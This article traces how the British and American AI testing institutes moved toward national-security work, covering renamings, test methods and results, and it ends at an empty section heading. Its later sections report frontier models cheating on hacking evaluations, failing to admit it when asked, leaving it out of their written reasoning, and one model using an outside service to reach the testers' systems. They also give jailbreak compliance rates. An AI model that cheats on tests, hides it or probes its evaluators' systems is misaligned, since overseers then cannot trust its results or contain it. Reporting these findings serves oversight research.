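# How the British and American AI testing institutes turned to national security in 2025, and what followed

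## Government testing of AI models before 2025

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Both started in November 2023 as AI safety institutes. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. The US Commerce Secretary renamed the American body in June 2025, also dropping the word "Safety", and it was renamed again in autumn 2026, with the initials CAISSI.

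By the end of 2024, much of the testing that the British and American institutes had published already dealt with hacking and biological misuse, although their founding remits covered much more than security.

### The founding remits

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught governments off guard. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the paper, the government argued that most testing of frontier models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It also argued that only governments could test for certain national security dangers, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The case for state testing therefore included national security from the start,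 alongside general public safety.

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute's launch coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of AI and the need to work together on frontier safety. The companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament a week later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023).

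Ministers asked the institute to examine four things. The first was whether a model makes it easier to mount a cyber attack or acquire chemical or biological weapons. The second was harm to society, which the government said included biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation, privacy harms and effects on democracy. The third was safeguards, the measures that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests. The fourth was abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release for the launch, described the same range of risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

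In the glossary of the British institute's founding paper, the UK government defined AI security as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, disruption or theft. It placed harm that people do with AI, including with chemical weapons, under AI safety, which covered every kind of deliberate and accidental harm. These definitions are a little surprising given that the institute was later renamed the AI Security Institute.

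The American institute dates from the same week. At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) set out tasks that suit such an agency: helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks. When NIST announced the institute's strategic vision in 2024, officials based the work on two principles: that beneficial AI depends on safety, and that safety depends on science.

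### How a pre-deployment test works

In a pre-deployment test, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. Government testers needed the developer's agreement, because neither Britain nor the United States had a law requiring developers to give them access to unreleased models. The UK government wrote that its institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. For access, the institute could only point to a pledge that the leading companies had given to the earlier taskforce. American testing was voluntary too. The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required developers of certain very large models to report the results of their own safety tests, but not to let government testers examine the models. A developer could decline a test, or take part and then release the model whatever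 the testers found, because neither institute had the power to block a release.

The developer then gives the testers access to a near-final version of the model for a limited period, and the value of the testing depends heavily on how much access they get. The British institute tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic, before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American center. A commentator in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* complained that this access looked "maximally shallow", a suspicion based on what Anthropic had left unmentioned. Testers with shallow access may miss dangerous abilities that users, who have far more time, later find. For comparison, the post noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

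If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a toxin, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards but doesn't show how much the model could have contributed. For a capability test, which measures what a model can do when asked, testers therefore need either a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals or tasks innocuous enough that the ordinary version will attempt them. To test the safeguards, they leave them on and try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the refusals.

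A capability test can underestimate a model if the testers give it a broken tool or an ambiguous prompt, and underestimating is the worse error when looking for danger. Staff therefore run trial versions on a separate set of tasks, check the results for faults in their set-up, and fix the prompts and tools before running the full set. They then report their findings to the developer, ideally before release. They may also publish some or all of the findings, though nothing in the arrangement so far requires it.

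### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, went through all of these steps. Both bodies gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published their results on 19 November. Each body ran its own tests, although the two worked together on method and interpretation, so the quotation marks around "joint" in MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) are partly justified. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

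The test covered four domains: biology, cyber (hacking), software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes four methods. The testers asked the model questions with known answers. They also ran it as an agent, using software that gave it a task, carried out each command it proposed and returned the output until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Experts watched it work and probed where it got stuck, and specialists attacked its safeguards. The testers variously compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

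These are the main capability figures from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies then called themselves:

| Tester and test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, 29 hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% |
| British institute, 14 hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| American center, 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
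| American center, 9 machine-learning engineering tasks | 57% | 48% |
| British institute, software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| British institute, general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The hacking figures are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The machine-learning figures are averages on a scale where 0% is a simple baseline and 100% is the best human result, or the highest possible score if there is no human result. The last two rows show success rates over single attempts.

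Most of the gaps are small. The scores of 32.5% and 35% on the American hacking challenges correspond to 13 and 14 tasks, and the gap in the British apprentice set is also one task. The lead in machine-learning engineering is wider, but US AISI and UK AISI did not find it statistically significant. They reported the runner-up's score as 46% in their detailed results and 48% in their summary.

The hacking results showed the models' limits more clearly. No model solved a public challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. In one of the harder British tasks, the upgraded Sonnet consistently found two of the target's three weaknesses, but it could not exploit the cryptographic one at the core of the task, even with hints. The British institute graded difficulty on a scale that went up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state. Most of its tasks were at the two lowest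 working levels and none were at the two highest. This range was adequate for the models of 2024 but would soon be inadequate for newer ones.

US AISI tested biology with five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as they did at reading tables. On DNA and protein sequences, it did worse than the experts without tools but slightly better than them once the testers gave it a programming tool with standard biology software. None of the questions tested weapons knowledge directly, which US AISI and UK AISI listed as a gap for later work. UK AISI also ran biology tests but withheld the results.

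The upgraded Sonnet did worst in the tests of its safeguards. The British institute took a jailbreak it had tuned on the previous Sonnet and used it unchanged on the upgraded model. The model complied with about 78% of harmful requests from a public collection on a single try, and with about 98% within five tries. The attack barely changed its accuracy on hard but harmless science questions, which went from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the model worked as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. The American center graded answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1, and under each of four jailbreaks at least half scored 4 or 5. The grader was a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet, since the ordinary version might have refused to read the material. The British testers concluded that the safeguards would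 not reliably stop a determined person, which they said was consistent with earlier research on other public systems.

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat any of these results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested an earlier version for a limited time, and at a cost well below what human experts would have charged for the same tasks. Models have advanced a great deal since then. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic (2026) had to consider whether the model could automate AI research and development. It concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold and behind its stronger models.

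### Security work before the new names

Two days after the upgraded Sonnet came out, Biden signed an order that tied the American center closely to the national security agencies. The order, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made the center the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation", the center was to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether the models could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on their own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The center was to share the results with the President's national security adviser and the developers,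 and to report to the President at least once a year.

Other agencies were given the classified testing. The National Security Agency was to build a capacity for rapid classified tests of cyber threats, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies that tested models had 30 days to share their results with the center, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

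In the memorandum, the Biden administration also told the center that its unclassified tests should address, "as appropriate", risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, such as those involving discrimination, bias, privacy and freedom of expression. The center's guidance for developers had to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people. But the one testing order that set a deadline and a number of models to test listed only security dangers.

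On 20 November 2024, the day after the joint results came out, the center announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it would chair, to put the memorandum into practice. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories represented through their parent departments. The taskforce's experts were to develop new tests together and run joint risk assessments covering nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce was created under Biden, so the change of government in January 2025 cannot explain its focus on national security.

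Britain's institute had similar ties, although Britain produced no comparable document in those months. The UK government had promised in 2023 that the institute would draw on the defence and national security community. One question set in the joint test, made up of 115 requests for direct help with crime, came out of consultation with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

### Scope, independence and the question of an emergency

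The joint test of 2024 had a much narrower scope, meaning the list of risks examined, than the founding remits, which ran from bias to loss of control. It included no measurement of bias or discrimination and no behaviour test, which looks at what a model does unasked, such as cheating or exceeding its instructions. The gap between the test and the British remit is smaller than it looks, because the government had expected to study harm to society partly after release, from usage data and incident reports. Still, anyone who notices that a report from 2025 or 2026 lacks a bias test has to consider that the 2024 test lacked one too.

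A testing body's independence depends on who appoints and removes its head, who pays, who grants access to models, who decides what the public can read, and who must act on the findings. The American and British institutes were much alike on these points in 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records that Raimondo chose the American center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly. The British institute was part of the science and technology department, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and its chair, Ian Hogarth, had come over from the taskforce. Both bodies therefore worked inside ministries whose political heads could change. They were funded by public money rather than by the companies, and the UK government had promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year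 to the end of the decade, provided the need continued. However, they needed the developers' consent to see unreleased models. Each body chose what to publish, and the British institute did not publish its biology results. Nobody was required to act on either body's findings.

A security framing presents AI risk mainly as a matter of national security and crime, and only secondarily as one of general public safety and rights. Securitisation theory describes how politicians turn an issue into a security threat in this way. A minister can adopt the framing in a speech, and it has no legal effect by itself, whereas declaring an emergency is a legal act. An American president who declares a national emergency can use powers that Congress has set aside for such cases, and British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

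Neither government declared an emergency to justify its change in 2025. The British government announced its institute's new name in a news release. NIST says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American body under its new name in June 2025, and does not mention an emergency. The name changes therefore brought no emergency powers over developers.

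## Britain renames its institute, February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Conservative ministers had founded the institute in 2023, before Kyle's Labour Party took power in July 2024. He and his officials explained the change in the speech and a press release that day, then on 24 February in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee.

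### What Kyle announced

The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Officials left loss of control out of the press release. The evening before the speech, Meyer (2025) wrote in the Fortune magazine article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be working on it. Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, contradicts this. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he called losing control of advanced systems catastrophic.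 Kyle (2025) was milder when he wrote to Onwurah, citing the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The institute therefore kept misuse, safeguards and loss of control from its 2023 remit. It no longer covered bias and discrimination, which had been part of its work on harm to society. Kyle didn't mention the rest of that work, such as manipulation and privacy, so it was unclear whether the institute would continue it.

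The institute's remit on crime grew with a new criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, starting with ways to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for making such images. Kyle said that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that looks for this material online, had seen reports of AI-generated cases quadruple in a year. The summary in MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) describes the institute's role as "broadened".

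In July 2025 the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the team's work, according to the technology news site UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The institute's accompanying post, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, gave cybercrime, impersonation scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) as examples of what criminals already did with AI. The institute had consulted the Home Office on crime for the 2024 joint test, but now it was to have a permanent team.

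Kyle also announced work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The institute and Dstl would assess the "dual-use" scientific capabilities of frontier models, meaning those useful for both ordinary research and weapons development. In Munich he described this as future work, but in the letter ten days later he wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl, which suggests that some cooperation already existed. He did not specify which tests Dstl would help to run, or who would decide what to publish. He also named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners. By November 2025, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd was describing the institute's work with Dstl and the cyber centre as close, according to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial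 Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the speech, the government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the day before. The two sides agreed to explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. They also planned to look at scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups. Anthropic would share data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and it left later purchasing decisions open.

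Another clause committed the department and Anthropic to continue the company's research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The department was now testing Anthropic's models for danger while planning to use them. Anthropic later announced that the department had chosen it to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, beginning with advice for people looking for work. A department that runs a public service on a company's model has more reason to hope the model passes than one that only tests it, though none of this shows that anyone softened a test result.

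### What stayed the same

The institute's name, stated priorities and list of partners changed, but it stayed within the technology department and Ian Hogarth remained chair. In March 2026, Lloyd was still answering Parliament's questions about the institute on the department's behalf (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers still described safety as its purpose. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that safety in AI was very important and "that is why we formed the AI Security Institute" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

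The institute gained no legal powers either. Kyle assured his Munich audience that its testing was "not a barrier to market access", and companies could still refuse to hand over a model. Soon after Labour took office, ministers had planned a short bill that would have made companies submit large models to the institute for testing. As Jackson (2025) explained in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, this would have turned the promises that nine companies made in November 2023 into a legal duty. The bill would have done more for the institute's independence than any other change under discussion that winter, because the testers would no longer have needed the companies' consent.

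The bill did not appear. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the junior minister replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and made no promise about the institute (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In June 2026 a peer was still asking for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

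Kyle's speech also changed the policy on publishing test results, though this attracted less notice. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (free for anyone to download and run) or closed. "While we can't discuss these results publicly," he said, "we will share them with our allies." In 2023 the government had promised to make the institute's work available to the world and to share results with the public where appropriate. Kyle repeated the instruction in his letter and his statement but left out the remark about not discussing results publicly, so it is unclear whether he meant all test results or only some. The institute had withheld some results before, but a minister was now presenting secrecy as normal for a whole class of tests.

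### The government's case

Kyle said that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so Britain had to deal with the dangers to get the economic benefits. He had made a similar argument in a written statement on 3 February, before that month's diplomacy began (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government had some reason to worry about trust. In its own survey, which the Bishop of Oxford quoted in the Lords on 10 February, 43% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact and 33% expected a negative one, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about improving public trust in artificial intelligence* (2025).

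Kyle also said the institute had found a clear upward trend over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. In 2024, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time. The institute had found ways round the safeguards of every model it had tested. Kyle expected the capabilities to keep improving, and agents working with little human instruction to create new risks.

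This is a good argument for doing more work on weapons and hacking, but it doesn't justify doing less on bias. Kyle gave other reasons for that. He said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He also said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but he offered no evidence for this in the speech or the letter. The survey had measured what people expected of AI in general, not of such an institute.

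Kyle (2025) gave a slightly different defence in his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, saying that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth likewise said the focus had been on security from the start. On this account the renaming altered very little, and Kyle did say in the press release that the institute's work "won't change".

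### The objections, and the replies to them

The department gave its firmest reply to Full Fact, a fact-checking charity. Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and said it was incorrect to leave bias and transparency out of the task of making AI safe. He was particularly concerned about who would examine companies' training data. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) quotes a department spokesperson's reply that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

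The spokesperson's claim is wrong about the institute's remit on bias, which the UK government had listed under "Evaluation priorities" in 2023. The government had also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, which is close to what Dudfield wanted. As Meyer pointed out, the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport or the emergency services. The claim is better supported on freedom of speech, which was not among the 2023 priorities. It is also closer to the truth about testing before release, since the 2024 joint test did not measure bias.

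Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that researches AI and society, objected that the government was abandoning work on risks it had promised to tackle. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with them. He also countered Kyle's argument about trust, saying that after scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, neglecting bias could itself turn the public against AI.

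Kyle said in his letter and statement that his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. But he did not describe either programme as examining frontier models before release, which the institute had the staff and access to do. He did not address the point about public opinion.

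AI Now, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected on security grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier models in defence. She argued that such models are themselves a security problem, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. The government had used "AI security" in a similar sense in 2023, before Kyle used the word mainly for what criminals and hostile states might do with AI. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine these flaws, but she warned that superficial scrutiny presented as security work could result in the systems being declared safe too early. She wanted the testing kept separate from partnerships with industry.

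The documents contain only a partial answer to this. Kyle described the work with Dstl as an assessment of what models can contribute to dangerous science, and he announced no military use of them in the speech. In any case, the institute did not certify systems as safe. The documents contain no reply about separation from industry. Kyle said the testing was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, and he published the agreement with one of them the same day.

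Other critics thought the institute was still too concerned with danger. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Bhatti argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to promote good uses of AI.

### Paris, Munich and Washington

The AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, ended on 11 February, three days before Kyle spoke. About 60 countries, but not Britain or the United States, signed its closing declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that growth should come before safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry.

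The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little in it on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. A Downing Street spokesperson said "this isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Law Gazette observed that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because the declaration was too weak and the Americans, to judge by Vance's speech, because they disliked regulation. But Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders declaration at AI summit* mentions earlier reports that Washington had objected to the wording and that Britain would not sign.

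Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) broke the news of the institute's new name on Thursday, citing sources. In a statement to Axios, Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", language similar to that of Vance's speech. Meyer saw Britain "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presents the change as an effort to align with the United States, as does the legal blog Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published nine months later.

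Their case that American influence led to the new name rests on timing and similar language. Neither Axios nor Meyer reported that anyone in Washington had asked for it. The evidence of American influence on the testing bill is stronger. According to Labour sources in The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), published on the day of Kyle's letter, ministers had delayed the bill because of Trump's election and were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government replied that it was still committed to legislation. A month later, Jackson reported that Onwurah's committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to American criticism of Europe's approach. If the sources were right, American influence did more to keep the institute's powers weak than to change what it tested.

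Several facts suggest that American influence was not the only reason for the renaming. The institute's published testing had concentrated on hacking, biology and safeguards before Trump took office. Kyle warned at length about loss of control, which was unlikely to please an administration whose vice-president had just mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Britain also renamed its institute before the Commerce Department renamed the American center in June.

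American influence seems most plausible in the treatment of bias and free speech. Kyle could have added a crime team and a defence partner without mentioning either subject, and the institute's pre-release testing would have looked much the same. But he or his officials disowned both subjects in all four documents, a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which included civil rights provisions. Kyle's stated reason, that scientists should stay out of political judgments, would also explain this, and nothing published so far shows whether that or American influence mattered more.

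## What the British institute has tested since the renaming

The British institute has published no test for bias since Kyle renamed it, but it does not seem to have published one before that either. Kyle did not announce the bigger changes since February 2025. The institute now runs behaviour tests, which the joint test of 2024 did not include. But its published reports on individual new models are now narrower than that test, and most of them are about hacking.

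### Subjects before and after the renaming

On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the institute outlined its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. On 6 May it published a research agenda setting out its priorities and the main risks it thought needed attention as models improved. Both appear on its website in a list of posts dated from February 2024 to October 2026. The table gives one dated example from that list for each subject and period, plus a cyber result from December 2026.

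| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | Rest of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 November 2024 | International exercise on testing agents, 17 July | Attacks on a simulated company network, 1 December |
| Chemical and biological | Tests of leading models, 20 May 2024 | Review of two years of tests, 18 December | Test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools, 26 October |
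| Safeguards | Principles for testing safeguards, 4 February 2025 | Example of an argument that safeguards are adequate, 29 May | Automated jailbreak of well-defended systems, 17 February |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Plan for research on loss of control, 23 August 2024 | Misalignment tests of three Claude models, 26 November | Tests for sabotage of safety research, 27 April |
| Persuasion and social effects | Study of whether people want human-like AI, 25 September 2024 | Persuasion experiments, 4 December | Test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, 8 June |
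| Bias | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The institute clearly kept working on loss of control, as Kyle had indicated in Munich. In the last row, "none listed" means that no title mentions bias or fairness. A paper or grant could touch on the subject without naming it in the title, but a regular bias test of frontier models would be hard to miss in a list this detailed.

Kyle therefore withdrew a promise that the institute had not visibly begun to keep. Birtwistle's objection still stands, because he objected to abandoning the promise, not to cancelling a test.

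The security framing probably changed the institute's work most on crime, a new part of its remit. The international exercise of July 2025 covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information as well as hacking. In December 2025 the institute described how it was working with the rest of government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Early in 2026 it published a way of measuring how far text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The 2024 joint test had included some requests for help with crime, but nothing on this scale.

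### Persuasion and other social research

In a November 2024 review of its first year, AISI named "the impacts on society" as one of five targets of its test suites, along with cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards. The work on societal impacts continued after the renaming, and the institute files much of it under the heading "Human Influence".

In September 2025 the institute published a large study of how people use AI to find political information and whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. In December the journal *Science* published its large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. In a paper of April 2026, the institute reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June the institute released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems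 disclose what they are when asked. The test is based on how real users ask the question, in five languages and in both text and speech.

The institute has evidently continued to do social research since the renaming. It could easily justify the persuasion work as security research, because a hostile state might use persuasive models to interfere in an election. Some of its other projects are harder to justify that way. In February 2026 the institute and the government's new Future of Work Unit reported on a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity in common tasks. In its review of 2025, AISI described a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effect on economic activity and "socio-affective alignment", which concerns how models affect people's feelings and relationships.

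These are research projects, though, not reviews of new models. A journal article usually appears months after the experiments, by which time the developers have released newer models. The institute has not published a finding on how persuasive or sycophantic a particular model was before its release, so a minister who wanted to know that about a new model would have to guess from studies of older ones.

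### From the Trends Report to Claude Mythos Preview

The institute published the fullest account of its testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems and arranges the main results by model release date to show trends. In chemistry and biology, the institute compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. It divided hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. For autonomy, it measured simple precursor skills, simplified versions of self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers) and simplified AI research.

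The UK government announced the findings in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Officials said the institute had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests. That remained true for about seven months. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress. Her two roles show how close the institute is to the ministers it informs.

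By then AI models were getting better at hacking faster than the institute had estimated. One of its measures is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute as saying that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since "significantly outperformed" even the faster trend. The institute did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend.

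Staff had also moved on from separate puzzles to cyber ranges. A range is a simulated network of computers with built-in weaknesses, where a model has to get from first access to a final goal by itself, over many steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it feared what it could do to real networks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article that appeared in The Indian Express, describes the institute as the only government body outside America with access to Mythos Preview, and reports that the institute's findings came out six days after Anthropic's announcement.

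AISI limited each run on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have improved its score. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of an industrial site. But it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

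GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones soon afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences. AISI has said that its ranges generally were not monitored and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The institute took the two results as a sign that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, it would have needed harder hacking tests even without the renaming.

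### Tests of what models do unasked

The institute's first published behaviour tests of named models appear in its list in November 2025, nine months after the renaming. It tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5) for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what developers and users intend. In April 2026 it published an update on whether models would sabotage AI safety research they were assigned.

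The clearest numbers come from AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defined cheating as reaching a goal by an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. Staff looked at runs of AISI's own hacking tests, where the model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated system. The model may break into that system, but it may not search the internet for the answer or attack the software that runs the test. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

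A second AI model read the record of each run and flagged rule-breaking. Staff adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases they had found by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, lists how often five models tried to cheat over 475 runs each: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are minimum figures, because the monitor may miss cases.

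The more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI took this to mean that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is. That seems reasonable, although five models from two companies are a small sample. The runs were also all hacking exercises, in which the model is supposed to break into systems, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary office work.

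When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin writes that most "would not admit" to any wrongdoing, which is a little harsher than the evidence, since AISI allowed that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the models' written reasoning was not enough either, because it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute could not check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to it. The developer's consent therefore still limits what testers can examine, even when they have the model itself.

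Cheating can also distort the capability tests, because a model that steals the answer looks more skilled than it is. AISI said its staff read the records by hand for every capability result they publish, and that to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating had inflated a published score. This takes time, which testers lack when a release is close. METR had already found that cheating significantly affected its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

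In one case in the study, staff set up a hacking task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. It should have worried the institute more than it apparently did. The institute published the case on 21 July 2026, and four days later other agents began taking similar actions against members of the public.

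### The institute's own incident

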